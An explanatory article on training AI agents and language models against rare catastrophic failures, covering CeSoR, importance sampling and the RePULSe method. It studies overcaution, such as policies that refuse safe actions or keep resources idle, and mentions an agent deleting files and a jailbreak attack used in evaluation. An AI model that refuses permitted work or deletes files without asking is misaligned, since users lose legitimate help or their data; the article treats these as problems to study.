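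Choosing which conditions to sample also helps training account for the severity of failures. The reckless policy described earlier gains 1 but loses 10,000 once in 1,000 times. Suppose the loss occurs only when a backup is missing. If the trainer removes the backup in half of the episodes and uses weighted rewards without a baseline, the update from a group of 16 averages −2.25, which is the true gradient, with a standard deviation of 1.1. About 99% of groups then push the policy towards care, whereas more than 99% pushed it towards recklessness under ordinary sampling. Clipping at a threshold of 1 would shorten most of the new updates but keep their average direction. The trainer must still avoid dividing by the group's standard deviation, because that would again remove the effect of severity on the update.

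### CeSoR

A designer may not know which conditions are dangerous, and the dangerous ones can change as the policy learns. The CeSoR algorithm (Greenberg et al., 2022) learns which conditions to sample. The designer only has to choose which conditions CeSoR may vary and a family of probability distributions over them.

In each training step, CeSoR draws 20% of its 400 episodes from the original distribution of conditions and the rest from its own sampler. It estimates the α-quantile from the 80 episodes drawn from the original distribution. It then selects the worst episodes and uses importance weights to refit the sampler to the conditions that produced them. This is the cross-entropy method, and for simple distributions the refit is a weighted average. For example, if a guard is present in most of the worst episodes, the sampler will place a guard more often in the next step.

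Few episodes fall in the worst 1% at first, so the sampler moves towards the tail in stages. It refits to about the worst 20% of its own episodes, then to the worst 20% of the next, more difficult batch. It stops tightening the selection once the cutoff for the worst 20% reaches the α-quantile of the reference episodes. The reference episodes also keep all the original conditions in the data, in case a condition that used to be safe becomes dangerous.

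Episodes run under harder conditions also help with the vanishing gradient. At α = 0.01, the quantile of the 80 reference episodes is their lowest return, so none of them contributes to the gradient. But many of the 320 harder episodes can fall below this threshold, and those do contribute. The scheme would be less reliable in a group of 16, because the 20% used as reference would be only about three rollouts, and the lowest of three lies on average at the 25th percentile.

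CeSoR also lowers α gradually from 1, reaching the target after 80% of the steps, to avoid blindness to success. In the guarded maze, an agent trained only on the worst 5% of its episodes took the safe, longer route in up to half of all episodes, but these were never among the worst 5%, so the updates never used them.

CeSoR needed both the sampler and the falling α. With the sampler but a fixed α, the agent still failed to learn from successful episodes. When α fell but the training conditions were ordinary, the agent learned the short route past the guard, because the early updates were close to ordinary average-reward training. With both parts, it saw the longer route succeed and met the guard often enough to avoid the short one. The sampler then gradually returned to its original settings, since the guard no longer affected the outcome.

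The table compares the three benchmarks.

| Benchmark and tail level | Conditions the sampler controls | Ordinary policy gradient | Standard CVaR gradient | CeSoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded maze, 5% | Presence and price of the guard | Takes the short, risky route | Fails to learn the longer route | Takes the longer, safe route |
| Driving behind an erratic car, 1% | Manoeuvres of the leading car | Has rare accidents | Keeps too far back, with a worse CVaR than the ordinary gradient | Cuts the CVaR cost by 28% |
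| Allocating servers, 1% | Frequency of sudden peaks in demand | Uses 4 servers by default | Uses 8 servers at all times | Uses 5 by default and adds more at peaks |

In the server example, the standard CVaR policy was overcautious and kept unused servers running all the time, while CeSoR responded to actual peaks. CeSoR worked even though its sampler's distribution fitted the problem badly. The ideal training episode would have had exactly one peak, which a binomial distribution cannot guarantee. These results come from networks with at most 32 neurons in the middle layer, so they show how the method works but not how much it would help a language model.

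Greenberg and colleagues clip the importance weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. This is harmless if the sampler changes the conditions only moderately. But if the sampler raises a failure's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, clipping increases the failure's weight from 0.002 to 0.2, and the estimated failure probability becomes about a hundred times too high. A trainer who keeps 20% reference episodes can avoid this error by treating the whole batch as one mixture. The denominator of each weight is then 20% of the original probability plus 80% of the sampler's, so no weight can exceed 5, and small weights need no lower limit.

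### Importance sampling in Tetris

Tamar and colleagues had earlier applied importance sampling to Tetris. They changed the game's random transitions so that difficult board positions became more common. They judged difficulty by V(s), the policy's own estimate of how well a game would go from position s. The modified game multiplies the normal probability of moving to s by e^(−ωV(s)) and rescales the results to add up to one, so a higher ω makes bad games more likely. They chose ω by minimising the estimated variance of the gradient on a sample of ordinary games.

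At α = 0.01 and 200 games per update, only two games sampled normally would fall in the tail. Importance sampling made training converge more than twice as fast. A game could last up to 1,000 steps, and its weight was the product of the ratios at every step, so the method depends on choosing an ω that keeps a few games from dominating. It also needs a simulator whose random events the designer can change. The designer of a coding environment can do this for network errors or missing files, but usually not for a real user's behaviour.

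### When the policy's own choices make failure rare

If the conditions are ordinary and the policy simply makes a terrible choice once in 1,000 times, the trainer needs another source of bad responses. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to produce them. Their method, RePULSe, starts by defining a target distribution for each prompt:

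σ(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · e^(−bR(y))

The exponential factor gives more weight to low rewards, and the factor π(y|x) gives more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to produce. If a failure scores 10 points below an ordinary response and b = 1, the exponential factor multiplies its relative probability by about 22,000, so a failure with probability 0.001 under the policy accounts for 96% of the target.

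Sampling from this target directly is impractical, so the second model learns to approximate it. Zhao and colleagues train it to cover the whole target instead of settling on one kind of bad response, because an uncovered kind would escape training. They draw several responses from this proposal and correct for its remaining errors with self-normalised importance weights. The policy's update combines the ordinary policy gradient with an added term:

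E_π[ (R − baseline) · ∇log π ] − λ · E_σ[ ∇log π ]

The added term lowers the log-probability of responses from the target, and λ controls its strength. In the experiments, the best λ was usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values reduced the average return too much, and lower ones did little to reduce bad outputs.

The learned proposal makes the small groups usable. If each group's five responses came from the policy itself, only 0.5% of groups would contain the one-in-a-thousand failure. In the other groups, self-normalising would put the entire penalty on ordinary responses, so the failure would receive about 0.5% of the penalty on average instead of 96%. With a learned proposal that fails half the time, the failure's share rises to 91%.

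The added term can also avoid the slowdown in which a failure's probability falls like 1/t. In the two-action model, as long as the target consists mostly of failures, the term lowers the log-odds of failure at an almost constant rate, so the failure probability shrinks by a nearly constant factor per update. This effect weakens only when the probability falls below about e^(−bL), where L is the reward gap. For b = 1 and L = 10, this threshold is about one in 22,000, and a larger b makes it much lower.

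RePULSe generates responses from two models, which takes about twice the computation. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave each method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many policy updates as the other methods.

### A toy experiment and two larger ones

The toy experiment used DistilGPT2, a small language model, with a single prompt, "This man is a", and responses of at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier provided the reward. Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad if it contained a token from a fixed list of mostly swear words. Because the responses were so short, they could calculate the total probability of a bad output exactly. PPO and ordinary policy gradients reduced this probability quickly at first, then made little progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower value, with almost the same average reward.

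This demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but the task was very forgiving. The basic version did not require fluent text, and late in training the policy typically completed the prompt with phrases such as "member member". When a strong penalty for departing from the original model kept the responses more natural, RePULSe still gave a better trade-off between return and bad outputs than training on a reward with extra penalties for low scores.

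The larger experiments used 20,000 training prompts, a mixture of ordinary requests and attempts to elicit harm. All methods penalized moving away from the original model. An output counted as bad if it scored below a threshold on a separate reward model.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
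| Responses per prompt in training | 5 | 4 |
| Score that counts as bad | Below −5, on a range of about −7 to 7 | Below −7, on a range of about −10 to 10 |
| New prompts and responses in the test | 10,000 prompts, 5 each | 2,500 prompts, 4 each |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |
| Tail level for CVaR | 0.01% | 0.3% |

On the smaller model, RePULSe improved the trade-off between average return and bad outputs when the rate of bad outputs was already low, and on the larger model it did so more generally. The results were similar when measured with CVaR, and RePULSe's advantage grew when all methods had the same number of policy updates. But the tail estimates use little data. Each run of the smaller model produced 50,000 test responses, so the worst 0.01% is only five responses.

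Zhao and colleagues also attacked the trained models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request. They counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 responses to the altered prompt was bad. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but the test covered only ten prompts.

Halving the number of updates hurts more when the policy is still improving quickly. In the main comparison, doubling ordinary training from two passes through the data to four brought only modest gains, so having half as many updates did little harm. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, the policy took longer to converge. RePULSe with two passes could still beat other methods with two passes, but it fell far behind those with four. Zhao and colleagues expect the advantage to return with enough training, but they lacked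 the computing resources to test this.

### Failures the proposal misses

Importance weights correct for failures that the proposal samples too often, but they cannot reveal failures it hardly ever samples. Suppose the policy has two kinds of failure, each with probability 0.0005. The proposal produces the first kind half of the time and the second with probability 0.00025. More than 99% of groups of 16 contain no failure of the second kind, and the failure-rate estimates from those groups average about 0.0005, half the true rate of 0.001. Nothing in these groups indicates that a kind of failure is missing, since across these groups the weights still average very close to 1, as they would under a perfect proposal.

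Keeping some ordinary rollouts, as CeSoR does, ensures that training can still sample every failure, but it does not make unknown failures more common. RePULSe also draws ordinary rollouts from the policy for its reward term, so a new kind of failure can still enter training at its natural rate.

Training the proposal has a similar limit. The proposal starts from the policy and can move gradually towards lower rewards if bad responses vary in severity. Zhao and colleagues found that a target graded by reward worked better than one that treats all responses below a threshold alike, which gives the proposal no signal if none of its samples falls below the threshold. If a catastrophe has no milder versions, even the graded target can't guide the proposal towards it, so the proposal would have to produce one by chance. Zhao and colleagues expect this problem to grow with better-trained models,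 because these seldom produce bad outputs at the start. A trainer could instead start the proposal from a deliberately unsafe model, which would supply failures immediately, but perhaps not the ones that the real policy is prone to.

### Failures that replace one another

Making one failure less likely makes something else more likely. Suppose an agent that wants to free disk space uses deletion command A with probability 0.6, uses deletion command B with probability 0.3, and asks the user with probability 0.1. The proposal finds command A, and training reduces its probability to 0.06. If the other two options keep their relative odds, B rises to 0.705 and asking rises to 0.235. The probability of A has fallen by 90%, but the probability of deleting files has fallen by only 15%, from 0.9 to 0.765.

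In a language model, the commands share parameters, so training against A may also reduce B. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that penalties spread to related outputs. When they subtracted a fixed penalty from all rewards below a threshold, a threshold of −3 reduced outputs with rewards below −5 more effectively than a threshold of −5 did. (The appendix omits the minus signs.) RePULSe also defines its target from the current policy, so B becomes prominent in the target once it becomes common in the policy. However, the added term does not act directly on B until the proposal learns to produce it.

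The choice of baseline can make such replacement much worse. In an early version, Zhao and colleagues compared each bad response with the average reward of the other responses from the target. Nearly all of these were bad, so those above the average received positive weights, and the policy soon learned to give answers whose rewards were low but not the lowest. Selecting the worst rollouts in a group and subtracting their own mean is the same mistake. The final version avoids it by lowering the probability of every response drawn from the target.

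### Oversampling and overcaution

A trainer who oversamples failures without weights trains the agent for a world where failures are common. Suppose an action gains 1 if a backup exists and loses 10 if it doesn't, and the backup is missing once in 1,000 times. The action gains 0.989 on average. Its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.78, so even a risk-averse trainer should want the agent to take it. If the backup is missing in half of the training episodes and the trainer omits the weights, the action loses 4.5 on average and the agent learns never to take it. This average equals the action's CVaR at α = 0.002 under the original failure rate, so the training is far more risk-averse than the trainer intended.

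The problem largely disappears if the agent can check for the backup. The best policy is then to proceed if there is a backup and stop otherwise, regardless of how often each case occurs. Unweighted oversampling gives the agent more practice in the dangerous case. It should cause overcaution mainly when the agent can't tell the two cases apart or learns a crude rule such as never deleting anything.

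RePULSe uses importance weights to correct from the proposal to the low-reward target, but deliberately omits the correction back to the policy's own failure rate. The added term therefore penalises low-reward outputs at full strength even if the policy rarely produces them. Because the weights for each prompt sum to one, a harmless prompt receives as large a total penalty as a dangerous one. For example, on a question about the health benefits of drinking water, the proposal produced nonsense, which training penalised as it did harmful instructions elsewhere. The added term does not by itself account for failures being much more severe on some prompts than on others.

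The published examples show little sign of overcaution. The trained policies declined or deflected requests for help with theft but still answered questions about drinking water and unblocking a drain. These are only a few examples from small models, and legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones would be a more relevant test. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a capable proposal model, which training has explicitly made harmful, could do significant damage if someone stole or released it.

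### Replaying stored failures

A trainer could also keep every failure and reuse it in later updates. If the policy has hardly changed, averaging over the failures from 100 updates would reduce the relative noise in the part of the gradient that discourages failure to a tenth of its level in a single update.

Because the policy changes, each stored failure needs a weight equal to its current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. A failure that has become ten times less likely gets a weight of one tenth. Weighted replay can therefore make updates less noisy, but it doesn't make the average update larger, so the failure probability still falls like 1/t. The weights also degenerate over long responses, as they do with any other proposal distribution.

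Replay adds another bias because the policy has already trained on the stored failures. Their probability has probably fallen more than that of similar failures that were never sampled. An estimate based on the stored failures would then understate the policy's risk, especially if there are few of them and the trainer reuses them often.

Unweighted replay keeps pushing the policy away from particular old responses at full strength. The policy may learn to avoid their exact wording but remain likely to make the same mistake in another form. Zhao and colleagues raise a similar concern that training on a fixed set of preferences may not teach a model to avoid bad outputs missing from the data.

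Storing the situation is safer than storing the response. The trainer saves the prompt, files and permissions that led to the failure and lets the current policy try again. The new rollouts need no token weights, and they can show whether the policy has replaced one dangerous action with another. Replaying the situation will produce many more failures if the failure was mostly due to something unusual in that situation. But if the policy made a one-in-a-thousand choice in an ordinary situation, a group of 16 new attempts has only a 1.6% chance of including another failure.
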